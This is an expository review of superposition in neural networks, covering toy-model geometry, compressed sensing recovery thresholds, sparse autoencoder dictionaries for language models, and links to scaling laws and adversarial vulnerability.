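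Where the frame potential allows antipodal pairs, it also allows many other arrangements. Thirty orthogonal antipodal pairs form a tight frame of 60 directions, and each direction has a total squared overlap of 1 with the others, all of it with its opposite. If this overlap were instead spread equally over the other 59 directions, each inner product would have magnitude 0.13 and the frame potential would be the same. With about half of the overlaps positive, an active feature would then cause a squared error of roughly 1/2 on the other readings before any bias, compared with zero for antipodal pairs.

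Elhage and colleagues call the geometric results unexpected and "too elegant to be true". Rankin's theorem and the loss for one active feature were enough to predict the plateau at 1/2, but nothing in the paper indicates that anyone did so beforehand. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) goes further in deriving the geometry, though it too accounts for shapes that researchers already knew about. It proves, under an added assumption, that the features of the toy model must separate into eigenspaces of the matrix WWᵀ and form a tight frame within each one. It also analyses training by gradient descent to explain why these arrangements are stable.

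### When a projected polytope keeps its faces

Donoho and Tanner use polytopes to determine which sparse vectors basis pursuit recovers for a given W. With three features, the vectors x whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most 1 fill an octahedron with corners at +1 and −1 on each axis. With n features, they fill a cross-polytope, the n-dimensional version of an octahedron. A vector with k nonzero entries, scaled so that their absolute values add up to exactly 1, lies on a face with k corners. There is one such face for every choice of k features and their signs.

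Multiplying by W projects the cross-polytope into m dimensions. Its corners go to the points ±w₁, …, ±wₙ, and some of its faces may end up inside the projected shape. As *Living on the edge* (2013) explains in its review of Donoho's work, basis pursuit recovers x if and only if the projection of x's face is still a face of the same dimension. If the face has moved inside, h = Wx lies inside the projected shape. Some other vector with a smaller sum of absolute values then produces the same h, and basis pursuit returns that vector instead.

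In the earlier example with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the octahedron projects to a hexagon with corners at ±w₁, ±w₂ and ±w₃. All six corners survive, so basis pursuit recovers every vector with one active feature. Only six of the octahedron's 12 edges survive. The edge from w₁ to w₂ is lost because w₃ sticks out beyond it. This is why basis pursuit failed when the first two features were both active at strength 1. It returned (0.25, 0, 1.25), which combines w₁ and w₃, and the edge between them survives.

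If W is random and n is large, the fraction of faces that survive changes abruptly. *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms* (2012) restates Donoho's theorem for fixed ratios m/n and k/m. Basis pursuit succeeds with high probability when k/m is below a critical value and fails with high probability when it is above. When m is half of n, the threshold is about 19% nonzero entries, close to the 17% that Candes and Tao found in numerical experiments. This threshold applies to most sparse vectors. According to *Living on the edge*, nobody had yet proved a similarly sharp threshold for recovering all of them at once.

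If feature values can't be negative, as in the toy model, the negative corners are unnecessary. Donoho and Tanner also treated this case in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* and in an earlier paper from 2005. The projected shape then has corners only at the feature directions and perhaps at the origin. More of its faces survive, which raises the critical point for m = n/2 to about 28%.

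When negative values are allowed, the polytope in the theorem differs from the one in the toy model. A triangle of feature directions corresponds to a hexagon, and a tetrahedron corresponds to a cube. For nonnegative values the two shapes can have the same corners, but the theorem still takes W as given, usually as random, and determines which inputs an optimiser can recover. The toy experiment instead examines which W training produces when the readout is a single ReLU layer. The theorem's threshold therefore doesn't predict whether training will produce a pentagon.

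Elhage and colleagues call the resemblance between the phase changes in the two settings "suspicious", but add that the connection isn't obvious. The threshold in compressed sensing applies to recovery of the whole vector and becomes sharp only as the dimensions grow. In the toy model, a phase change is a change in how the network stores one feature, and it can occur with a single dimension.

### Codes that compressed sensing would reject

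Donoho and Tanner's criterion shows how many active features each of the toy model's shapes can handle with nonnegative values and the best sparse optimisation. All three edges of a triangle are on its boundary, so any two active features are recoverable. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by representing red, green and blue as the three directions of a triangle. Every colour that uses at most two of them has its own point in the plane. A colour that uses all three can share a point with another colour. For example, a salmon pink, (1, 2/3, 2/3), lands on the same point as a dark red, (1/3, 0, 0).

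A tetrahedron can handle three active features in the same way, but the pentagon and the antipodal pair are reliable for only one. In a pentagon, two features that aren't neighbours, each active at strength 1, produce the same activation vector as the feature between them at strength 0.62. From that vector, basis pursuit returns the single feature instead of the pair.

An antipodal pair sends the input (1, 1) to zero, so it breaks the restricted isometry property at two active features. If values could be negative, recovery would fail even with one active feature, since +1 on the first feature and −1 on the second give the same h. The pair's coherence is 1, the largest possible value. Someone choosing W to recover every sparse vector would reject any matrix with such a pair, but the toy networks tended to learn antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity.

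The failures are rare, however. With 60 features stored as 30 pairs, only 30 of the 1,770 combinations of two features collide. If six randomly chosen features are active, the chance that no two are partners is about 76%, and the ReLU readout is then exact. With ten active, the chance is about 41%. Random directions would do much better with sparse optimisation, since Donoho and Tanner's threshold suggests that most combinations of up to about 17 features could be recovered, although a formula for large n is only a rough guide at this size. With a ReLU readout and no bias, random directions do much worse than pairs, because one feature active at full strength causes a total squared error of about 1 across the other readings, as large as the error from not storing that feature at all.

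Compressed sensing favours directions that all overlap a little, because an optimiser can use the whole pattern of h to separate them. A ReLU readout can't do this because it computes each feature separately. Training therefore produced codes that work very well with one active feature at a time and fail completely on a few combinations.

### How the shapes change

The regular shapes depend on the features being identical. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features in two dimensions at p = 0.05, which gives a regular pentagon, and then varied how often one feature was active. When that feature was more common, the other four directions moved away from it, and when it was rarer, they moved closer. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. The losses of the two arrangements cross at this point.

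Similar jumps occur during training. In one network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, the dimensionality of some features jumped from one value to another, and the loss fell suddenly at the same moments.

A different task can remove the small shapes altogether. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share dimensions form one large block. They explain this by comparing large and small blocks. In one large block, the network can divide its dimensions freely among the features, but each feature's share fixes its length relative to the others. This constraint does not raise the loss in the quadratic model, because the lowest loss requires the same relation between share and length. Small blocks limit the possible shares, since each block must have a whole number of dimensions, but the network can scale each block independently. Scherlis and colleagues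 suggest that this independent scaling is useful to the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues.

The activation function also matters. In a comment on the original paper, Sachan reported that the phase diagrams looked quite different across activation functions, and that some functions seemed to produce more sharing than others.

Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the paper's authors, added a comment saying that cleaner shapes often appeared when more features competed for space, especially when the features were very rare. Longer training also seemed to help. They had investigated this only briefly. Competition also seems to explain why, in the ReLU autoencoder with six features and three dimensions, even a feature vastly more important than the others could share a dimension. Scherlis and colleagues found that this didn't happen with six features in five dimensions, presumably because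 one antipodal pair among the less important features makes enough room.

Which shapes work well also depends on how success is defined. Ivanitskiy and colleagues keep the toy model's readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), but let features take only the values 0 and 1, and require only that the output be positive for exactly the active features. They prove that nearly tight frames with low coherence succeed with high probability when the average number of active features is at most of order m/log n. If the layer must succeed on every input, fewer features can be active. The number can be of order √m for equiangular tight frames, whose overlaps all have the same size, and of order √(m/log n) for random directions. A layer of antipodal pairs fails this stricter test with two active features, however wide it is.

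Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, but thought it "much more uncertain" that the geometry would carry over. Their toy data had independent features, and they thought the features in real networks would almost certainly be unequal.

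## What sparse autoencoders found in language models: number and frequency of features

If large language models use superposition as the toy networks do, a layer should have more interpretable directions than dimensions, and only a few of those directions should be active on any one input. Starting in 2023, researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for both signs. They also expected a small dictionary to miss rare concepts that a larger one would include. Their results depended partly on how they set up the dictionary, especially the number of latents.

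### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds its own output to. This vector has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. Their dictionaries had between half and eight times as many latents as the vector has dimensions.

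They scored each latent with an automated test:

1. GPT-4 reads five fragments of text on which the latent is strongly active and writes a description of what they have in common.
2. GPT-3.5 uses only this description to predict the latent's activity on ten other fragments, half of them chosen for strong activity and half at random.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

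In the early layers, latents scored well above single dimensions, random directions and the directions found by standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents of one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The SAE's reconstruction also lost information. Substituting it for the activations of one layer of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens.

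In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained a one-layer transformer and used SAEs to decompose the activity of its 512 neurons. They trained the SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and examined one with 4,096 most closely. They preferred SAEs to stronger algorithms partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network cannot extract, whereas an SAE's encoder is built much like the network's own layers.

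One of the researchers rated samples of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples included weak activations as well as strong ones, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strong activations. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where a rating above 8 meant quite interpretable. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer of neurons provides.

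In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. To test whether latents were specific, they picked four with simple descriptions and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating examples of each latent fitted its description. The examples with the strongest activations fitted very well. One of the four latents responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

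Names like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" fit the weaker activations poorly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the bridge is irrelevant to the text most of the time this latent is active. Bricken and colleagues had measured the same effect for a latent that responds to Arabic script. That latent is highly selective, since Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which it is active. That share falls from 98% when the latent is strongly active to 25% at its weakest activity.

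In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It had the most working latents of these early dictionaries. Their SAEs keep only the k largest latents on each token instead of using an L1 penalty.

With the reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. A more common measure uses the model's performance with the layer set to zero as the baseline, and by that measure the same dictionary recovers 98.2% of the lost performance. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, because zeroing the residual stream makes a model's predictions very poor. Gao and colleagues also reported that many latents, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning across randomly chosen activations.

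| Source | Model | Dimensions | Latents | Dead latents | Quality of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 512 | 256 to 4,096 | few below about 2,048 latents | perplexity rises from 25 to 40 |
| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer transformer | 512 | 4,096 | 4% | 79% of the layer's benefit kept |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | unpublished | 34 million | 65% | at least 65% of variance explained |
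| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | unpublished | 16 million | 7% | equal to 10% of training compute |

A dead latent is one that stays inactive over a large sample of text, 10 million tokens in the last two studies. The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the dictionaries.

These models are now several generations old, and most later work uses open dictionaries. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries in several sizes, up to about a million latents for some layers. Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) extends the collection to the Gemma 3 family.

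### More directions than dimensions

Cunningham and colleagues could train dictionaries on the residual stream of the Pythia models with at least four latents per dimension before some latents stopped activating. When they trained on neurons instead, with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents in some layers were active enough to test, so the working latents in those layers did not outnumber the neurons. Bricken and colleagues got more working latents per neuron, using far more data and periodically resetting dead latents. Of their 4,096 latents, 168 were dead and 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million, which left 3,636, or about seven per neuron.

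With 7% of its latents dead, the GPT-4 autoencoder has about 15 million working ones. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's width, but the largest version of GPT-3 had 12,288 dimensions. Unless GPT-4 is far wider than that, the working latents outnumber its dimensions by hundreds to one or more.

The first expectation therefore seems to hold easily, but researchers chose to give the dictionaries more latents than dimensions, and an SAE might have filled such a dictionary even without superposition. Interpretability scores don't settle this, because Cunningham and colleagues found that latents in dictionaries smaller than the layer were about as interpretable as those in larger ones. The larger dictionaries did reconstruct the activations more accurately.

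Better reconstruction is weak evidence by itself, because extra latents reduce the error even on data with no structure. Gao and colleagues checked this by training SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the width of the language model GPT-2 small. The error fell in proportion to n^−0.04, where n is the number of latents. For activations from GPT-2 small, the exponent was about −0.26. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes about 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on real activations, excluding any error that no dictionary can remove. Real activations clearly have structure that a larger dictionary can exploit, but that structure need not be a long list of separate features.

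As another control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each of the network's weight matrices, which keeps the individual weights but destroys the structure learned in training. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled network. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. The richer latents in the trained network must therefore reflect something it had learned, not only the statistics of the text.

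### How sparse the activity is

If fewer than 300 of 34 million latents are active on a token, the average latent is active on fewer than one token in 110,000. Excluding dead latents raises this to about one in 39,000. This sparsity results partly from the SAE's L1 penalty or its limit of k active latents.

However, the limit of k applies to each token, not to each latent. An SAE that may use 32 latents at a time could meet the limit by using the same 32 on every token, and with some data that would give the lowest error. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that most latents were rarely active. The logarithm of a latent's frequency roughly followed a normal distribution, and frequencies varied widely. Training produced many latents that were active very often only when they raised k towards the layer's width of 768. The rarity of most latents is better evidence for sparse features than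 the low average is, because the method did not force it.

Some latents were active on many tokens even at low k. In GPT-2 small, two latents that track a token's position in the text were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. A third, which marks the first token, was active on about 30%, and one for repetitive text on about 20%. Frequencies in these dictionaries are far from uniform, whereas the toy experiments mostly gave every feature the same probability p.

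The most common latents often included pairs with nearly opposite directions. These resemble the antipodal pairs of the toy model, but Gao and colleagues suspect that a fault in the SAE's training causes them. One latent in each pair has no clear meaning and seems only to cancel the other when it activates by mistake.

The recovery theorems offer a rough check on whether so many latents could fit. With k = 300 active features out of the 11.7 million working latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, and every unspecified constant set to 1 as before, sparse optimisation needs about 3,200 dimensions. A linear readout that is accurate for one fixed set of active features needs about 4,900. Both are ordinary widths for a large language model. But a linear readout with a threshold would need at least 170,000 dimensions to identify which features are present for every possible set of 300. An SAE's encoder is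 a linear readout followed by a ReLU, so if the latents corresponded to real features, it would have to make errors on some combinations of them. As with the word vectors, nobody used these formulas to predict the size of the dictionaries.

### Rare concepts and larger dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues checked whether their dictionaries had latents for concepts such as chemical elements and cities, and compared the results with how often each concept appeared in the training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent, while rare concepts usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one token in 12 million. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

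This looks like the toy model's behaviour, in which rare features are the first to be dropped, but the limit here is the number of latents in the dictionary rather than the number of dimensions in the network. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet only about 60% of the boroughs had latents in the largest dictionary, so the SAE left out information that the model had kept.

The SAE's loss explains most of the relation between how often a concept occurs and whether it has its own latent. Giving a concept its own latent lowers the average error roughly in proportion to the concept's frequency, so training assigns the limited number of latents to common concepts first. This would happen with any activations built from concepts of unequal frequency, whether or not the network had fewer dimensions than concepts. The relation therefore confirms an expectation about dictionaries but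 provides little evidence about superposition.

The training data also limit how rare a learned feature can be. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about 40 times. They also treated any latent that did not activate for 10 million tokens as dead and gave it extra training to make it active again, so the lowest frequency a latent can have is roughly one in 10 million tokens.

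The number of working latents also shouldn't be taken as the number of features. In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, leaving about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working ones. The share of dead latents depends heavily on the training method, so this increase doesn't show that the model was running out of features. Without precautions, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in a dictionary of about 2 million for GPT-2 small. They prevented most of this by starting each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and by training dead latents to reproduce what the working ones had missed.

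### Why the size of a dictionary is not a count of features

When a dictionary grows, its new latents cover concepts that the smaller one missed and also divide up concepts that it already had. Bricken and colleagues call the second effect feature splitting, and their best example concerns base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, which was active throughout base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to single digits. The researchers did not understand the third at first, but then noticed that the strings it responded to decoded to readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

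These distinctions reflected a difference that the network used and that the smaller dictionary had averaged over. The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens before the model reads it, merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The latent for digits therefore made the model less likely to predict a digit next, while the latent for letters did not.

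It is unclear whether the single base64 latent was one feature, three, or dozens. A still larger dictionary for the same network had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. Latents can merge as well as split as the dictionary grows, so the splits don't form a neat tree. Greenspan and colleagues treat dictionary size as a cutoff that the analyst imposes, like the resolution of an image, and argue that it should match the finest distinctions the network has learned.

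Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is a definite set of fine-grained features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would recover. In a smaller dictionary, each latent would represent a group of similar features. If so, increasing the dictionary size should eventually stop producing new features, but no experiment has yet shown this. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a bend in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, which might have marked a correct decomposition, but found a smooth curve.

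Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries. According to the formula, dictionaries with 32 active latents leave about 36% of the variance unexplained at 1 million latents and 30% at 16 million. Extrapolating far beyond the data gives 25% at a billion. The error flattens towards about 20%, but each doubling of the dictionary size still removes about a tenth of the error above that floor, so the formula does not single out a particular size. The floor surprised Gao and colleagues because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. They suggest that part of the activation vector may be noise without usable structure.

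A made-up example shows how splitting can continue forever. Suppose a network stores the time of day as a point on a circle, with midnight opposite noon. Ten evenly spaced latents, with one active at a time, leave 3.2% of the variance unexplained, and a hundred leave only 0.03%. Each of the hundred would be easy to interpret, because it would respond to a particular quarter of an hour or so. Yet the network stores a single quantity in two dimensions, and no number of latents is the right one. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token. It would reconstruct every activation vector perfectly, but we would learn nothing about structure from it.

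### Counting features without choosing the number

A better test would fix the list of features before looking at the network. Shi and colleagues propose counting how many features one can read back per dimension, after stating the type of decoder, the distribution of feature values and the permitted error. Adding latents to a dictionary can't raise this count. To use it on a language model, one would label many properties of text, fit a readout for each on some of the data and count the readouts that stay within the permitted error on new data. If more than m properties pass, and none is a combination of others, then n exceeds m.

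The test needs a readout with a ReLU or a threshold, because a linear readout limits how many features can pass. For uncorrelated features, the R² values of the best linear readouts add up to at most m, by the rank argument given earlier. If the test requires an R² of 0.9, at most m/0.9 features can pass, which is 568 in a layer with 512 dimensions. That is only about 11% more features than dimensions, however many the layer stores. The readout must also be simple, because a powerful decoder could compute a property that the layer doesn't represent. To guard against this, one could change the activations along each direction and check that the model's output changes accordingly.

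The main obstacle to demonstrating superposition is labelling. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of a review or a person's occupation, and checked whether some latent in the dictionary predicted each one. These tasks are useful for comparing dictionaries, but even a perfect result on all 61 would not show that GPT-2 small represents more features than its 768 dimensions.

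Another approach is to count only latents that reappear after retraining. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer from a different random initialization, trained a new dictionary on it, and found the closest match to each original latent. The median correlation between a latent and its match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. So about 1,800 of the 3,636 latents had a match with a correlation of at least 0.72, while the layer had 512 neurons.

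This is probably the most direct evidence in these studies that a layer has more reproducible directions than dimensions. However, several latents may share the same match, which would make the number of distinct ones smaller. The two dictionaries also had the same size and the same kind of training text, so they might divide a continuous quantity, such as the time of day, in similar ways. A recurring latent therefore need not be one of the network's own features. A high score on the usual tests does not prove that it is one, either. Shi and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of these tests.

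## Two predictions tested: loss against width, and adversarial vulnerability

Researchers can also test superposition through its consequences, without counting the features in a trained network. If features share dimensions, a wider layer should reduce the interference among them, and a model's loss may fall with width at a rate set by geometry. Interference could also make a network easier to fool, because an attacker can choose inputs that activate features that interfere with one another. Shi and colleagues list neural scaling laws and adversarial vulnerability among the phenomena that superposition might explain.

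### Weak and strong superposition

The loss of a language model falls roughly as a power of its size. Researchers have measured these scaling laws since 2020 but disagree about their cause. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for a cause using a variant of the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. In this variant, each feature i has its own probability pᵢ of being active, and some features are more common than others. Active values range from 0 to 2, and in most runs one feature is active on average. Liu, Liu and Gore fixed the number of features n at 1,000 or 10,240 and trained networks of many widths m.

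Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With enough weight decay, the vectors for rare features shrink to zero, and the network stores roughly the m most common features. They call this weak superposition. They also tried negative weight decay, which pulls every feature's vector towards length 1. The network then stores nearly all n features, with overlapping vectors, which they call strong superposition.

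Under weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from features that the network has dropped. If it stores the m most common features perfectly, the loss is

(4/3)(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + pₙ),

where 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. How quickly this falls with m depends on the data. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1 and n much larger than m, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width removes only about 13% of the loss. If the frequencies don't follow a power law, the loss doesn't either.

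Under strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m however the frequencies were distributed. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 when the frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. At a given width, the loss was also lower than under weak superposition.

### Why the loss falls as 1/m

When n is much larger than m, the Welch bound puts the smallest possible coherence at about 1/√m. Interference enters the loss as squared overlaps, so Liu and colleagues expect the loss to shrink as 1/m.

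The size of a single overlap isn't enough to establish this, because each active feature interferes with n − 1 others. If n = 1,000, m = 100 and every overlap equals the Welch bound, 0.095, the squared overlaps between any one direction and the others add up to 9. With a linear readout along each feature's own direction, storing a feature would then cause nine times as much squared error as dropping it.

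The bias and the ReLU prevent this. If one feature is active, with a value of at most 2, it adds at most 0.19 to any other reading, so a bias of −0.19 on every output removes all the interference. The active feature's reading is then up to 0.19 too low, which is a squared error of at most 0.036. Dropping the feature would give an average squared error of 4/3. In general, the error from the bias is about 4/m, so doubling the width halves it. The best linear readout can't match this, because its average R² is at most m/n, which rises only from 5% to 10% as m goes from 50 to 100.

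No arrangement can keep all overlaps equal for more than m(m + 1)/2 features. In the trained networks, around m²/2 features had directions longer than 1, and their average squared overlap was close to the square of the Welch bound. The other features were rarer and more crowded. When α is large, these crowded features seem to account for most of the remaining loss, and the exponent rises. Liu and colleagues found the exponent to be roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so the 1/m law held up to an α of about 1.5. They explain the two extremes but do not solve the model, and they describe the combined rule as an observation.

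### The output layers of language models

To compare the toy network with real models, Liu and colleagues used tokens as the features instead of SAE latents. A language model's output layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores each possible next token by the inner product of its vector with the final activation vector. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, while these models have at most a few thousand dimensions.

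They examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token's vector had a clearly nonzero length, which they take as evidence of strong superposition. The average squared overlap between token vectors roughly followed 1/m, though the points were too scattered for them to fit a line.

They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

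loss = C/m^a + a constant for each combination of family and collection.

The constants represent uncertainty in language that greater width cannot remove, along with other differences between families. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to 1 but more than two standard errors below it. The researchers also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on Chinchilla, another series of language models.

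Token frequencies provide some evidence against the weak account. In the four collections, α was close to 1. For 50,000 tokens with α = 1, the weak account predicts that doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce the loss due to dropped tokens only from 36% to 30% of its maximum. The strong account predicts that this would halve the part of the loss that depends on width, which is nearer to the fitted result.

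The overlaps are less informative because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained output layer would give about the same result. The measurement does show that training has not crowded the token vectors into a small part of the space. Tokens outnumber dimensions because the model's designers chose a large vocabulary, so the count doesn't show that training packs extra features into the hidden layers.

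The exponent doesn't identify superposition as the cause either. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as m^2.52, and the loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35. The loss therefore falls as m^−0.88, and any explanation of the known scaling law would imply the same relation to width. The match is still some evidence for the geometric argument, which could have given a very different exponent. But other explanations also give 1/m, including models in which many parameters do the same job and their errors average out. Liu and colleagues argue that those models apply mainly to networks with more capacity than they need.

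Wider models in these families are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues accept that some of the loss must come from the processing between layers. They suggest that model designers roughly balance depth against width, so that both parts of the loss shrink at similar rates. To separate the two parts, one could train models of different widths with the same depth and data.

The derivation for language models also assumes that the final activation vector points exactly along the correct token's vector. The loss could then become arbitrarily small if the token vectors grew longer. Liu and colleagues argue that the uncertainty of language prevents this, because the model often has to spread its probability over several tokens. They did not study why language models store every token without the negative weight decay that produced strong superposition in the toy network. They also did not change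 the amount of superposition in a language model and measure the effect on its loss, which would test the mechanism more directly.

### Interference as a way to fool a network

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network get it wrong. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that superposition makes such attacks easier. Before the bias and the ReLU, their toy network estimates feature i by multiplying the input by row i of WᵀW. Without superposition, the first row is (1, 0, 0, …), so the estimate of the first feature changes only if that feature changes. With superposition, the row looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). An attacker can slightly raise the features with positive entries and lower those with negative ones, and all these changes push the estimate in the same direction.

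If an attacker can change the input by a length of at most r, the most effective change is parallel to the row and shifts the reading by r times the row's length. When the network stores n features as a tight frame of unit-length directions, the squared entries in each row add up to n/m, so the attacker can cause n/m times as much squared error in the reading as in a network without superposition. An ordinary sparse input causes much less error with the same overlaps.

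The attacks were at most 10% as long as the average input. Gradient descent had trouble finding attacks on very sparse data, because the ReLU outputs were zero 99% of the time and gave no gradient. Elhage and colleagues instead calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension, as expected from the n/m factor. They presented the experiment as a test of the argument about WᵀW, so here the explanation came before the result.

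Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the test with 100 features, 20 dimensions and 30 values of p between 0.1 and 1. With the calculated attacks, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. They also used a standard gradient attack, after adding a little noise to avoid zero gradients. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but they could not explain why vulnerability dropped noticeably when the network stored features in antipodal pairs. Changing p changes the inputs as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis think sparser inputs should make attacks harder, so the comparison may understate the effect of superposition.

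When a matrix has the restricted isometry property, basis pursuit can recover every sufficiently sparse input and tolerate small worst-case disturbances. Their claim that compressed sensing guarantees recovery only under random conditions, not adversarial ones, is therefore too pessimistic. The toy network is vulnerable partly because its readout is much simpler than basis pursuit.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which the correct answer could be calculated after any change to the input. Each input contains numbers that count as evidence for n classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions and then scores the classes. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one. When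 m was equal to n, the network gave the classes orthogonal directions, and no attack succeeded in 1,000 attempts at each attack size. When m was smaller than n, attacks succeeded, and for a fixed m the network became less robust as the number of classes increased.

The attacks also pointed in nearly the direction the geometry predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the predicted direction is exactly the gradient of the difference between two class scores. A method that follows gradients should find something close to it with or without superposition.

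Stevinson and colleagues' result on transfer is more informative. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that this could happen if correlations in the data led both networks to arrange their features in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues varied those correlations. When the data forced the networks into nearly identical arrangements, 98% of attacks transferred. When the data were uncorrelated, the arrangements varied and only 5% transferred.

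Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process images, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that makes a network mistake a truck for a car also shifts the scores of unrelated classes, such as horse and ship. The overlaps between class directions should predict these shifts if the attack exploits interference. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, where each class could have had an orthogonal direction, so a shortage of dimensions for the classes can't be the only cause of the vulnerability. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they have not shown that it is necessary.

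The same correlation can appear without a deliberately narrow layer. In a transformer with 384 dimensions, increasing the weight decay raised it from 0.14 to 0.79 and reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance from 29 to 6. In the toy network of Liu and colleagues, weight decay reduced superposition instead. The results probably differ because the toy network can drop rare features, whereas a classifier has to represent all ten classes and can only fit them into fewer dimensions.

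### Does robustness require fewer features?

Elhage and colleagues also suggested that a network would have to give up superposition to become robust, and so would represent fewer features. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data. In their brief experiment, this reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks whose norm was 80% of the input's.

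Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks on half clean and half attacked data. At a given sparsity, these robust networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one pair they compared closely, the average interference in the ordinary network was twice that in the robust one. However, the robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their remaining superposition, so the number of features per dimension alone doesn't determine vulnerability.

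For a realistic case, they used versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. They couldn't count the features, so they trained SAEs on the activations and measured the reconstruction error. With the same number of active latents, the error was lower for the more robust networks. They attribute this to reduced superposition, since fewer features should be easier to reconstruct, and say they can't think of another cause. But adversarial training might also lower the error by removing parts of the activations that have no sparse structure.

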